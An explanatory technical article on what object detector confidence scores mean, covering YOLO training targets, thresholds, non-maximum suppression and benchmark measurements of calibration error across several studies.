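# Object detector confidence scores: how well they show that an object is present, and what a sharp fall under attack means

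## Boxes, scores and thresholds

An object detector is a program that finds certain kinds of things in an image, such as people, cars and dogs, and draws a rectangle around each. Driver-assistance systems, robots, security cameras and counting software use detectors. The detector gives each rectangle a confidence score between 0 and 1. Darkness, fog or a pattern printed to mislead the detector may lower a car's score from 0.9 to nearly 0 while the car stays where it was. People naturally read the score as the chance that the object is really there, so it matters in practice how far that reading holds.

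Many of the detectors in everyday use belong to the YOLO ("you only look once") family. These single-stage detectors predict all boxes and scores in one pass over the image, whereas a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold something and then classifies them. The company Ultralytics maintains several YOLO versions, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes its current family. The smallest of the five sizes, YOLO26n, covers the 80 classes of COCO, the field's usual benchmark, which is a large collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn boxes. Anything outside the class list counts as background. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector for people and dogs only, for which trees, fences and frisbees are all background.

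### From thousands of candidates to a short list

A detector returns a list for each image. Each row holds a class name, a box (four numbers, usually the pixel positions of the top-left and bottom-right corners) and a confidence score. *Understand Object Detection*, a lesson from Ultralytics' online course, uses a photograph of a bus and four people as an example. YOLO26n returns five rows, with the bus at 0.88 and the people at 0.87, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.65. The person at 0.65 stands at the left edge of the picture, which cuts off about half of their body. Ultralytics says lower scores are normal for partly visible objects.

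Those five rows are what remains of a much longer list. According to Ultralytics, the standard YOLO26 output for a 640 by 640 pixel input holds 8,400 candidate boxes. Each box has a separate score for every class, so 80 classes give 672,000 scores for one image. Each score starts as a logit, an unbounded number, which a sigmoid function converts to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid works on one class at a time, so a box's scores need not add up to 1. The highest becomes the box's confidence score.

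Two filters then shorten the list. The first discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold, which Ultralytics sets to 0.25 by default. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object, a few pixels apart, so the second filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), reduces their number. Within each class, NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, removes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains.

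How "heavily" two boxes overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. In the bus photograph, about three quarters of one person's box lies inside the bus's box, but their IoU is only about 0.10 because the bus's box is much larger. The bus's box cannot suppress the person's, because their IoU is below the default NMS limit of 0.5 and because NMS by default compares only boxes of the same class.

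When two people stand shoulder to shoulder, their boxes may overlap by more than the limit, and NMS then deletes one person's box as a duplicate. Ultralytics advises raising the limit for crowds, for instance from 0.5 to 0.7, although this leaves more duplicate boxes. On the bus photograph, a limit of 0.95 increases the number of boxes from five to eight. YOLO26 can also work without NMS, using a second output branch trained to produce a single box per object. Jocher and colleagues present this branch as the default, but Ultralytics' later documentation makes the version with NMS the default because it is slightly more accurate. Both branches still use the confidence threshold.

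### Hits, false alarms and misses

To judge a detector, people draw boxes around the real objects by hand, and a program matches the detector's boxes to them. The usual matching rule goes back to the PASCAL VOC benchmark and is still in use. For example, Adeniji (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, takes the predicted boxes from highest to lowest confidence and accepts a match at an IoU of 0.50 or more. The class must also agree, and each real object can be matched only once. A matched box is a correct detection. A surviving box without a match is a false alarm, even if it overlaps an object that has already been matched. A real object is a miss if no surviving box of the right class overlaps it enough.

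Precision is the share of listed boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the list contains. Moving the threshold changes both. In the lesson, Ultralytics also runs the bus photograph at a threshold of 0.05, prints all ten resulting boxes, and marks which are correct. The table combines the company's box counts with those markings, and its other figures are calculated from them.

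| Confidence threshold | Boxes listed | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 71% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 80% |

The miss in the last row is the person at the left edge, whose detection has a score of 0.65. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 removes that detection from the list, although the photograph, the box and the score have not changed. A photograph with nobody in that spot could have produced the same list, and a program that counts pedestrians from it will count three. Counters, trackers and alarms generally work from this list, so they do not receive the detections that the threshold removes.

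Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding which mistake is worse. Ultralytics recommends a low threshold where a miss is serious, as in safety alerts, and a high one where users would notice every false alarm, as in photo search. On this photograph, any threshold from about 0.2 to 0.6 gives a perfect result with YOLO26n, but that range applies only to this model and this picture. Batra (2024), in *Object detection*, ran YOLOv8n, an older and similarly small model, on the same file. The bus scored 0.87 and the people 0.87, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.30, while a box labelled "stop sign" scored 0.35. YOLO26n also detects a "stop sign", with a score of 0.12, which Ultralytics identifies as a real road sign with the wrong label. If Batra's box is on the same sign, no threshold for YOLOv8n can remove that false alarm without also removing the fourth person, who scored lower.

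Even a single model can give the same object in the same photograph different scores. In another lesson, Ultralytics' *Predict on an Image*, YOLO26n scores the bus at 0.88 when it processes the photograph alone and at 0.90 when it processes it together with a second image. The photograph is the same in both runs, but the blank padding around it differs. The 0.02 difference matters little, but it shows that the score depends on the model and the whole input, not only on the scene.

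A miss does not have to mean that the detector produced nothing at the object's position. Miller and colleagues traced misses through the inside of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the single-stage RetinaNet, and separated five ways in which they come about:

- no candidate box covers the object;
- a candidate covers it, but the step that adjusts the box moves it off;
- the box is good and a wrong class gets the high score;
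- the box is good and no class scores above the threshold;
- the box is good and scores above the threshold, but NMS removes it in favour of a worse-placed box with a higher score.

When a single-stage detector misses an object, a missing candidate box is the less likely explanation, because the candidates cover the image so densely. RetinaNet, for example, places 163,206 of them on an image of 640 by 480 pixels. Miller and colleagues also found that errors that look like badly placed boxes in the detector's output arise mostly in the part of the network that assigns class scores. The mix of causes differed between benchmark photographs and images collected by robots, so proportions from one setting may not apply in another. Still, in many misses the detector produced a usable box but scored it too low.

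### Four questions and one number

People use the confidence score to answer four questions that are easy to confuse: whether a region contains any object, whether the object belongs to a given class, whether the box fits the object, and whether a region with no box is empty.

Older YOLO versions scored the presence of an object separately from its class. YOLOv5, for example, estimated whether a box held any object and multiplied this objectness score by the class score. A result of 0.45 could come from 0.9 for the object and 0.5 for the class, or the reverse, and anyone with access to both scores could tell which. Recent versions have dropped the separate output, and YOLO26 gives one number for presence and class together. In the case of the "stop sign" at 0.12, something is certainly there, and the low score is accurate only for the label. However, "any object", in a detector, always means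 any object in its list of classes. COCO has no class for other road signs, so a benchmark would treat the box as a false alarm on background.

The output also has no separate number for how well the box fits the object. In *TIDE*, a toolbox for sorting detection errors, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) distinguish boxes with the wrong class from boxes that fit poorly. A box of the right class counts as a localisation error if its IoU with the object is between 0.1 and 0.5, and as a detection of background if its IoU is below 0.1. They point out that how much a poor fit matters depends on the job. A doctor can correct the outline of a tumour by hand, but a robot arm that reaches for a slightly misplaced box may drop the object. NMS relies on the implicit assumption that the highest-scoring box also fits best, and the last of the five routes to a miss occurs when that assumption is false.

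In the bus photograph YOLO26n also produces a second, narrower box on the cut-off person, with a score of 0.18. As an answer to "is there a person here?" that is far too low. As a verdict on an unnecessary extra box it is about right. (The printed corners give the two boxes an IoU of about 0.57, more than the stated NMS limit of 0.5, and it is not clear why the weaker one is still in the list.)

Emptiness is the hardest of the four, because an empty region has no row in the list and so no score. Evaluation gives little information about empty regions either, because researchers report true negatives, places where the detector correctly finds nothing, less often in detection than the other outcomes, according to *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023). In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) regard the missing score as a safety problem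 for automated driving, which depends on knowing whether the road ahead is clear. They built a detector that estimates the probability that a region is empty. Their network estimates the density of object centres at each point in the image, and adding up that density over a region gives the expected number of centres in it, Λ. If the centres follow a Poisson process, as their model assumes, the probability that the region contains none is exp(−Λ). An expected 0.1 objects means a 90% chance that no object is centred there, and an expected 0.5 means 61%.

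Riedlinger and colleagues tested the idea on street scenes from German cities. They drew 50 random boxes on each image and compared the predicted probability of emptiness with how often the boxes were free. For boxes of 1,000 pixels, the average gap in one version of the network was 0.003 when "free" meant that no object had its centre inside the box, and 0.08 when it meant that no object's box touched the region at all. When they derived a probability of emptiness from the scores of two conventional detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, the gap was 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. This shows that a reliable probability of emptiness cannot simply be derived from scores that training fitted to boxes. It does not show that the detectors work badly at their own task, because nobody designed their scores for this purpose, and both found objects somewhat more accurately than the new model did.

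### A ranking or a probability

Calibration is the standard test of whether a score can be called a probability. If a detector is calibrated, about 80% of all boxes scored 0.8 are correct, and the same holds for other scores. Calibration describes groups of boxes, so no single photograph can confirm or refute it. It also covers only the boxes the detector outputs, so even perfect calibration does not show whether objects are present where there is no box.

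Mean average precision (mAP), the usual benchmark figure, summarizes how precision and recall trade off as the threshold moves, averaged over the classes. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not test calibration. Halving every YOLO26n score would leave the order and the mAP unchanged. The bus would then score 0.44 and the highest-scoring person just below that, so a threshold of 0.50 would return no detections for a street with a bus and four people in it.

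Ultralytics describes the score in two ways that do not quite agree. Its glossary entry, *Confidence*, defines the score as the model's estimate that a prediction is correct, and adds that 0.9 can be used as a probability only if the model is calibrated. Its course states that the YOLO26 score is not calibrated and lists "the model is 88% sure this is a bus" among typical beginner errors. The course recommends using the score for ranking and choosing the threshold from validation images taken by the camera that will be used. On that advice, scores of 0.88 for the bus and 0.65 for the person at the edge show that the detector ranks the bus higher, but not that the person is 65% likely to be there.

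## What training makes the score measure

A score's meaning depends on the values the network was trained to output. People first draw the true boxes on the training images. For every candidate box the network produces, a program computes a target, which is the value the score should have had, and a loss, which grows with the gap between score and target. Training adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this over many images. In use there are no targets, so the score is a prediction of the target the box would have received if someone had labelled the image. The definition of the target has changed several times across YOLO and related detectors, so a score of 0.6 can mean different things in different versions.

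### Presence times fit in the first YOLO

Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, defined the confidence of a box as

Pr(Object) × IoU,

the probability that the box holds an object, multiplied by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Their network divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. If the centre of an object falls into a cell, the better-fitting of the cell's two boxes becomes responsible for that object, and its target is its IoU with the true box. In a cell without an object, both boxes have a target of zero. An image with three objects in three different cells therefore has 3 boxes whose target is an IoU and 92 boxes in empty cells whose target is zero.

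The program can calculate the IoU during training because someone has drawn the true box. A new photograph has no such box, so the IoU in the formula is the network's estimate of how well its box fits, based on how well similar boxes fitted in training.

The loss in this first version is the squared difference between score and target, and the value that minimises a sum of squared differences is the average. Suppose that, among many boxes the network cannot tell apart, 95% hold an object and those boxes have an average IoU of 0.70. The other 5% have a target of zero, so the average target is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. The network also estimates the probability of each class on the condition that an object is present. In use, the detector multiplies the two outputs. If the class "car" has a probability of 0.90, the final score is

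0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.60.

Here the chance that some object is present is 95%, and the chance that a car is present is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The score of 0.60 is much lower than either because it also depends on how well the box is expected to fit. The score would also be 0.60 if the box were sure to fit perfectly and there were a 60% chance that an object was present, which could only be a car. The network outputs presence and fit as one number, so even someone with full access to its outputs could not separate them.

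In practice, the best score is higher than this product because Redmon and colleagues halved the weight of the loss for boxes without an object. They did this after finding that the many empty cells pushed scores towards zero so strongly that training could become unstable. For a box with a 50% chance of holding an object and an expected IoU of 0.70, the product is 0.35, but the score that minimises the weighted loss is 0.35 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.47.

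YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 kept a separate objectness score and multiplied it by a class score. The multiplication is the same however objectness is trained, but the product reflects how well the box fits the object if the objectness target is the IoU, and not if the target is 1 for every box matched to an object.

### Putting the fit into the class score

Many other single-stage detectors were trained to give a class score of 1 for the right class and 0 for everything else. This is closer to what people expect a confidence score to mean, but it does not distinguish a tight box from a loose one on the same object, so NMS may remove the better-placed box.

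*VarifocalNet* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this lowers accuracy. The study took a version of FCOS, a single-stage detector, and replaced parts of its output with the true values just before NMS. It measured accuracy by COCO's average precision (AP), which averages over ten required IoU levels from 0.50 to 0.95, so tight boxes count for more. Ranking boxes by the detector's own class scores gave 38.5 AP. Setting the score of the right class to 1.0 at every location assigned to an object raised AP only to 43.1. The class was then always correct, but all boxes on an object had the same score, so NMS could not use the scores to choose which one to keep. Setting the score to each box's true IoU instead raised AP to 74.7. Replacing the predicted boxes with the true ones gave only 56.1.

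Good boxes were therefore already among the candidates for most objects, but the scores did not identify them. This agrees with what Miller and colleagues found when they traced missed objects. The 74.7 is an upper limit, because the true IoU is unknown when a detector is in use. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector, VarifocalNet, to predict the IoU, and it improved on its baseline by about 2 AP. Its training target is the IoU with the true box for the right class, and zero for all other classes and for background.

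FCOS normally multiplies its class score by a second estimate, "centerness", which is higher near the middle of an object. Multiplying the perfect IoU scores by this estimate lowered AP from 74.7 to 67.4. An imperfect second factor can worsen a good ranking, which is one argument for training a single score rather than multiplying two.

Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *TOOD*, started from a related problem. The location that recognises an object best is often not the one that draws the best box. In one of their pictures, an older detector recognised a dining table at a location where its box fitted a pizza better. They measured the agreement between the two tasks with

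t = s^α × u^β,

where s is the candidate's current score for the right class, u is its IoU with the true box, and the exponents α and β set the influence of each. For every object, the candidates with the largest t become positive examples, and the rest count as background.

Feng and colleagues wanted to use t instead of 1 as the label for positive examples, but t can be very small. With α = 0.5 and β = 6, a candidate with a score of 0.1 and an IoU of 0.6 has a t of about 0.015, close to the 0 used for background. The network failed to converge when the labels became too small, so the researchers rescaled t separately for each object to make the largest target equal the largest IoU among that object's positive candidates. If that IoU is 0.6, the largest target is also 0.6, even if the object is clearly visible.

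### The target in current YOLO versions

YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26 have no objectness output. According to Ultralytics' *YOLO 架构详解*, a Chinese edition of its architecture guide, their output stage has one branch for the box and one for the classes. With COCO's 80 classes, YOLO26 produces 84 numbers per candidate: 80 class scores and 4 box values.

The rescaled t is the training target for the class scores. In Ultralytics' loss code, α is 0.5 and β is 6, so overlap affects t far more than the current score does. Raising the overlap from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles t, whereas halving the class score reduces it by less than a third. The target-assignment code measures overlap with CIoU, a variant of IoU that also penalises a box for being off-centre or having the wrong proportions. The main branch selects up to ten positive candidates per object. The table shows the targets for three invented candidates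 on one object.

| Candidate | Current class score (s) | Overlap (u) | t | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.249 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.091 | 0.17 |

All three boxes lie on a real object of the right class, and each alone would count as a correct detection at an IoU of 0.50. Candidate B currently has the highest score, but training will lower it to 0.47 because A fits better. This leaves one box per object with a clearly higher score than the others, which NMS keeps. A score of 0.47 can therefore be exactly the training target for a box on an object that is certainly there. The second, narrower box on the cut-off person in the bus photograph, which scored 0.18, may be an example.

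YOLO26's other output branch, which works without NMS, uses the same loss but a different number of matches. Jocher and colleagues describe first selecting seven candidates, then keeping one. With a single match, the rescaling cancels the class score out of the target, so the target equals the candidate's own overlap. If A is the match, its target is again 0.90, but B and C now have targets of zero. The same box can therefore have a target of 0.47 in one branch and 0 in the other.

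The loss is binary cross-entropy, −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)] for a target y and a score s. Like the squared difference, it is smallest on average when the score equals the average target. A fully trained YOLO26 model's score therefore estimates the average target for similar-looking candidates. The score is lower if such candidates are often background or another class, if their boxes tend to fit loosely, or if a neighbouring candidate usually fits better.

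### Why a visible object can score low

A loosely fitting box is the simplest reason for a clearly visible object to get a lower score. If the network recognises a car with certainty but predicts that its best box will overlap the car by 0.6, the score should be about 0.6. The edges of long objects, open umbrellas and animals with their tails out can be hard to place even when the objects are easy to see.

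Doubt about the class can lower the score even when an object is certainly present. Suppose a vehicle is certainly present and the expected overlap is 0.9, but half of the vehicles that look like this are cars and half are trucks. Each class then has an average target of 0.45. The detector reports only the highest class score, so the vehicle gets 0.45 instead of 0.9.

Small objects get lower scores because the same error in pixels reduces their overlap with the true box more. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels is 4 pixels too far to the left, its IoU with the true box is 0.92. For a box of 10 by 10 pixels, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.43. Redmon and colleagues noted this effect in the first YOLO, whose main source of error was badly placed boxes.

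Training could also miss very small objects. The usual assignment considers only candidates whose centre point lies inside the true box, and these points are at least 8 pixels apart. A smaller object may contain none and so receive no positive candidates. The current loss code gives every candidate without an assigned object a target of zero, so such an object would count as background despite its label. YOLO26 avoids this by treating any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when it selects candidates. In Jocher and colleagues' test on a YOLO11 model, this raised AP for small objects from 29.0 to 29.6 and overall AP from 46.6 to 46.8. The change guarantees that tiny objects are used in training, but it does not make their boxes easier to place.

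Truncation, where the edge of the picture or another object hides part of something, gives the network less evidence for the class and may leave the border of the box uncertain. The person at the left edge of the bus photograph scored 0.65, which could reflect doubt about the class, a loose box, or both.

The last cause is how rare objects were in the training images. Suppose a faint bright spot is 100 times as common at candidates on a target as at candidates on background, but only one candidate in 1,000 lies on a target. Of the candidates with such a spot, about 9% are on a target, so even a perfectly fitted network will give them a score of only about 0.09. If the camera is later pointed at a place where targets are common, the network will still output 0.09, even though a much larger share of these candidates will be on targets.

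The final score alone is not enough to tell which of these causes applies. The same is true when an attack lowers the score, because the attack may affect the evidence that an object is present, what class it belongs to, or how well the box fits it.

### Why benchmarks reward the order of scores

Developers choose training targets largely by their effect on mean average precision, which uses the order of the scores but not their values. Suppose an image contains three real objects and a detector lists four boxes, which from highest to lowest score are correct, correct, false and correct. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, which averages 0.92. Swapping the last two boxes would raise the average to 1, because the false box would then come after all the correct ones.

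The benchmark also calculates average precision separately for each class before taking the mean. Among boxes with a score of 0.5, 90% of those labelled bus and 40% of those labelled person could be correct, and the result would not change as long as the boxes in each class stayed in the same order. Someone who applies one threshold to all classes would notice this difference in accuracy.

A perfect IoU-aware score would not be a calibrated probability that a box is correct. If a detector's score always equals the box's true IoU, every box scored 0.8 has an IoU of 0.8 with its object. All of these boxes are correct under the usual rule, which requires an IoU of 0.50, provided that each is the only box on its object. Under a rule that requires 0.85, none are. Calibration would require 80% of them to be correct under either rule. Real detectors' scores also contain ordinary errors, and benchmark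 measurements of calibration don't separate those errors from this mismatch.

A thread on Ultralytics' user forum, *Miscalibrated yolo26*, describes an extreme case, though it is an anecdote about one model and nobody in the thread checked the figures independently. The user had trained YOLO26 to find a single class of tiny objects, mostly bright spots under 100 pixels in area, and half of the training images contained no object. The model reached an mAP of 0.62 at an IoU of 0.50, in line with other architectures the user had tried. However, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was highest at a confidence threshold of 0.003, far below the default of 0.25.

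These scores cannot have been probabilities. F1 is twice the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of listed boxes and real objects. Adding a box with probability p of being correct adds 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, which raises F1 only if p is more than half its current value. If the scores were calibrated, the best threshold would therefore be half the best F1, and a best threshold of 0.003 would mean a best F1 of 0.006. But an average precision of 0.62 on a single class requires an F1 of at least about 0.48 at some threshold. If the user's figures are right, boxes that scored just above 0.003 were correct at least about a quarter of the time.

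The imbalance between targets and background, which the user suspected, may have contributed to the low scores. Rarity alone can't fully explain them, because it lowers the real chance of a target along with the score. Loose boxes on tiny objects might explain scores that are too low by a factor of two or three, but not by a factor of 80. Something else probably kept the scores far below the average training target, and the thread does not establish what it was.

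A reply in the thread pointed out that mAP remains valid because it depends on ranking, and suggested running the model with a threshold of 0.003. It also offered code that gives positive examples ten times their normal weight in the loss. For an average target y, the score that minimises the weighted loss is 10y / (10y + 1 − y), so a score of 0.003 would become about 0.03 and 0.50 would become 0.91. If training reached these values exactly, every box would keep its rank and mAP would stay at 0.62, but the detector would look much more confident to a person reading the scores.

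## Benchmark tests of calibration

The way detectors learn their scores gives good reason to expect a gap between the scores and the share of boxes that are correct, but the size of the gap has to be measured. Researchers do this by running a trained detector on labelled images, grouping the boxes by score, and comparing each group's mean score with its precision.

### Comparing scores with precision

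Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, turned this comparison into a single number, the detection calibration error (D-ECE). They sorted boxes into bins of similar score and calculated

D-ECE = Σ (n_j / n) × |c_j − p_j|,

where n_j is the number of boxes in bin j, n is the total number of boxes, c_j is the mean score in the bin and p_j is its precision.

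Suppose a detector returns 400 boxes. A hundred of them have a mean score of 0.9, and 78 of those are correct. The other 300 have a mean score of 0.4, and 150 of those are correct. The gaps are 0.12 and 0.10, so

D-ECE = (100/400) × 0.12 + (300/400) × 0.10 = 0.105,

or 10.5 in the percentages that most studies report. This detector is overconfident at 0.9, where fewer boxes are correct than the score suggests, and underconfident at 0.4, where more are. D-ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so the 10.5 reveals neither direction. For that, researchers draw a reliability diagram, which plots precision against score bin by bin.

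D-ECE gives every box the same weight, and detectors tend to return many boxes with scores near zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this as a drawback. For example, a detector might return 9,000 boxes that score 0.02, of which 2% are correct, and 1,000 boxes that score 0.5, of which 90% are correct. Its D-ECE would be only 0.04, although the scores of the 1,000 boxes that anyone would use are too low by 0.4.

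Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors*, showed that adding dummy boxes to the output of two detectors lowered their calibration error without changing their average precision. Each dummy was one pixel in size and had a score of 0, which was exactly right because it could never match an object. Real output contains many similar boxes. ATSS, a single-stage detector, returned 86.4 boxes per COCO image, against an average of 7.3 real objects. Many studies therefore discard boxes below some score before they measure anything, so their results depend on the cut-off they choose.

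### Comparing scores with fit

D-ECE treats a correct box with an IoU of 0.51 exactly like one with an IoU of 0.95. That is awkward for detectors such as VarifocalNet or YOLO26, whose training targets depend on the overlap. Oksuz and colleagues proposed a localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE), which compares the mean score in each bin with

precision × mean IoU of the correct boxes.

They calculate it for each class separately and then average over the classes, so that common classes do not dominate.

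Suppose all 400 boxes in the example belong to one class, and the correct boxes have a mean IoU of 0.85 in the high-scoring group and 0.75 in the low-scoring group. The scores should then be 0.78 × 0.85 ≈ 0.66 and 0.50 × 0.75 ≈ 0.38. The gaps are now about 0.24 and 0.03, and the LaECE is 0.078. The boxes at 0.4 are slightly overconfident by this measure, though they were underconfident by the first.

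LaECE still gives no credit to a box with an IoU of 0.48, because the usual minimum is 0.50. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues therefore removed the minimum in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024). Their version, LaECE₀, compares the score with the mean IoU of all boxes in the bin, counting false alarms as an IoU of 0. They illustrate the difference with two cars, whose boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The table gives the ideal score under each measure for these two boxes and for an added false alarm.

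| Box | IoU | Ideal score, D-ECE | Ideal score, LaECE | Ideal score, LaECE₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 0.74 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Second car | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| False alarm on empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) gives a single definition that covers such measures. It uses a measure of overlap, such as IoU, and a "link function" ψ that converts the overlap into a degree of correctness between 0 and 1. A detector is calibrated if, among boxes with score s, the average of ψ(IoU) is s. If ψ jumps from 0 to 1 at an IoU of 0.5, this is the condition behind D-ECE. If ψ leaves the IoU unchanged, the average IoU among boxes with score s must be s. An intermediate choice is a ψ that rises in a straight line from 0 at an IoU of 0.5 to 1 at an IoU of 1, which would count a box with an IoU of 0.75 as half correct.

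The choice matters in practice because improving one kind of calibration can worsen another. Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted the scores of Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, to match precision on COCO. Its D-ECE fell from 12.8 to 0.9, but its LaECE rose from 13.2 to 16.3. The two measures conflict because a score cannot equal both the precision and the precision multiplied by the IoU unless every correct box fits perfectly. A claim that a detector is calibrated therefore needs to state what counts as correct.

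### Position, size and non-maximum suppression

The first measurements covered detectors that are now old. Küppers and colleagues tested three pretrained ones on COCO's validation photographs, with a score cut-off of 0.3. When a box needed an IoU of at least 0.6 to count as correct, Faster R-CNN had a D-ECE of 19.2 and R-FCN, another two-stage detector, had one of 11.7. When the threshold was raised to 0.75, the errors for the same boxes and scores rose to 32.5 and 26.1.

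Küppers and colleagues also sorted the boxes by position and size. R-FCN's error grew towards the edges of the image, where, they point out, a pedestrian stepping into the road from the side first appears. In *From Black-box to White-box*, Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021) found larger errors near the edges for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet too, and suggest that objects cut off by the frame are harder to detect correctly. The person at the left edge of the bus photograph is cut off in this way, so a score of 0.65 there may not mean the same as 0.65 in the middle of the picture.

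The clearest result on size came from SSD, an early single-stage detector. Küppers and colleagues measured a calibration error of 11.4 for it, using bins that separated boxes by width and height as well as by score. Adjusting the scores without regard to size lowered the error only to 10.7, while an adjustment that also used width and height lowered it to 4.7. Averaging can hide such errors, because a bin that mixes large boxes scored too low with small boxes scored too high may look right. Calibration is not consistently worse for small objects. In Popordanoska and colleagues' tests, Faster R-CNN had a larger calibration error on small objects than on large ones in the PASCAL VOC photographs (47.7 against 30.8), but a smaller one on COCO (35.7 against 40.8).

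Schwaiger and colleagues also tested whether the error comes from the network or from the clean-up step, NMS. They compared the boxes before and after NMS, using only the class "person" and the same cut-off of 0.3. Before NMS, Faster R-CNN's scores were fairly well calibrated, with a D-ECE of 4.6 at a required IoU of 0.6. After NMS, the D-ECE was 9.4 and the detector was clearly overconfident.

A hypothetical example shows how non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes overlapping boxes, can make a detector overconfident. Suppose a detector puts ten overlapping boxes on a person and two on a coat stand, all with a score of 0.8. Schwaiger and colleagues count any box that overlaps a real object enough as correct, including duplicates, so 10 of the 12 boxes are correct, or 83%. NMS leaves one box on the person and one on the coat stand, so precision falls to 50% while both scores stay at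 0.8. In the real test, NMS reduced Faster R-CNN's output from 37,355 boxes to 4,496. Both detectors tested were overconfident again after NMS, even when their scores had been calibrated before it.

RetinaNet, by contrast, was underconfident before NMS. Afterwards it was overconfident below a score of 0.5 and underconfident above it. It is trained with the focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right and so pushes scores less strongly towards 1. "Overconfident" therefore does not describe all detectors. It fits Faster R-CNN and UP-DETR, a transformer detector that Kuzucu and colleagues tested, but whether it fits RetinaNet depends on the range of scores.

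### Putting duplicates into the score

Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, removed NMS and made the score reflect the chance that a box is a duplicate. For each box, their method finds the largest IoU with any higher-scoring box of the same class. It then replaces the score with an estimate of how often boxes with that score and overlap were correct on labelled images, counting duplicates as wrong. A box that scores 0.9 keeps a high score if it overlaps no higher-scoring box of its class. If it almost coincides with one, it stays in the list but gets a much lower score.

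On COCO, with a version of Faster R-CNN, ordinary NMS gave an mAP of 40.8 and a calibration error of 7.8. Adjusting the scores after NMS reduced the error to 0.22. The new method reached an error of 0.03 and an mAP of 41.4, which is about the same mAP as the best alternative to ordinary NMS. The difference between 0.22 and 0.03 exaggerates the improvement, because the new method keeps many duplicates with scores near zero, which lower the average error as Oksuz and colleagues' dummy detections did.

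Another run in the same study shows that scores can be better calibrated without being useful. When Gilg and colleagues left out NMS and adjusted each score without looking at overlaps, the calibration error was 0.11, half the error with NMS and the same kind of adjustment, but the mAP was only 13.6. The scores correctly reflected that most boxes were duplicates but did not distinguish the duplicates from the boxes worth keeping.

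### One detector, many calibration errors

The results for Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs vary widely between studies. The studies use different versions of the detector and different measurement rules.

| Study | Measure | What counts as correct | Boxes included | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues | D-ECE | IoU of at least 0.5 | up to 100 per image | 7.8 |
| Schwaiger and colleagues | D-ECE, people only | IoU of at least 0.6 | score of at least 0.3 | 9.4 |
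| Küppers and colleagues | D-ECE | IoU of at least 0.6 | score of at least 0.3 | 19.2 |
| Popordanoska and colleagues | smoothed estimate without bins | IoU of at least 0.5 | score of at least 0.5 | 20.5 |
| Kuzucu and colleagues | LaECE₀ | the IoU itself | cut-off chosen for each class | 27.0 |
| Küppers and colleagues | D-ECE | IoU of at least 0.75 | score of at least 0.3 | 32.5 |

A calibration error is hardly usable without these details. Popordanoska and colleagues measured the effect of the cut-off alone, using Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the error from 22.6 to 28.5.

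Kuzucu and colleagues argue that such choices had led the field to a wrong conclusion. Several groups had added an extra term to the training loss to improve calibration, and reported that this worked better than adjusting the scores after training. The usual comparison included only boxes that scored at least 0.30. Cal-DETR, one of the detectors trained this way, did best at that cut-off, but a simple adjustment after training did better at every other cut-off tested.

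The earlier comparisons had also fitted the adjustment on photographs from a different collection. When Kuzucu and colleagues did the same, Deformable DETR's D-ECE on COCO was 14.2, worse than the 12.8 without adjustment. Fitting the same adjustment on COCO photographs not used in training or testing gave 1.3, compared with 8.7 for Cal-DETR. On Cityscapes, the untreated detector had been trained too little. With more training and larger images, its D-ECE fell from 13.8 to 2.9, compared with 4.0 for Cal-DETR under the same conditions.

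### Measurements on YOLO models

The table includes no YOLO detectors, but Gilg and colleagues tested two older ones, YOLOv3 and YOLOX-L, and found calibration errors of 1.6 and 1.8. Both are well below the errors for most other detectors in their study, but the figures cover up to 100 boxes per image. When they calculated the error for each class and then averaged the results, it rose to 3.0 and 4.6, which means errors in different classes had partly cancelled out.

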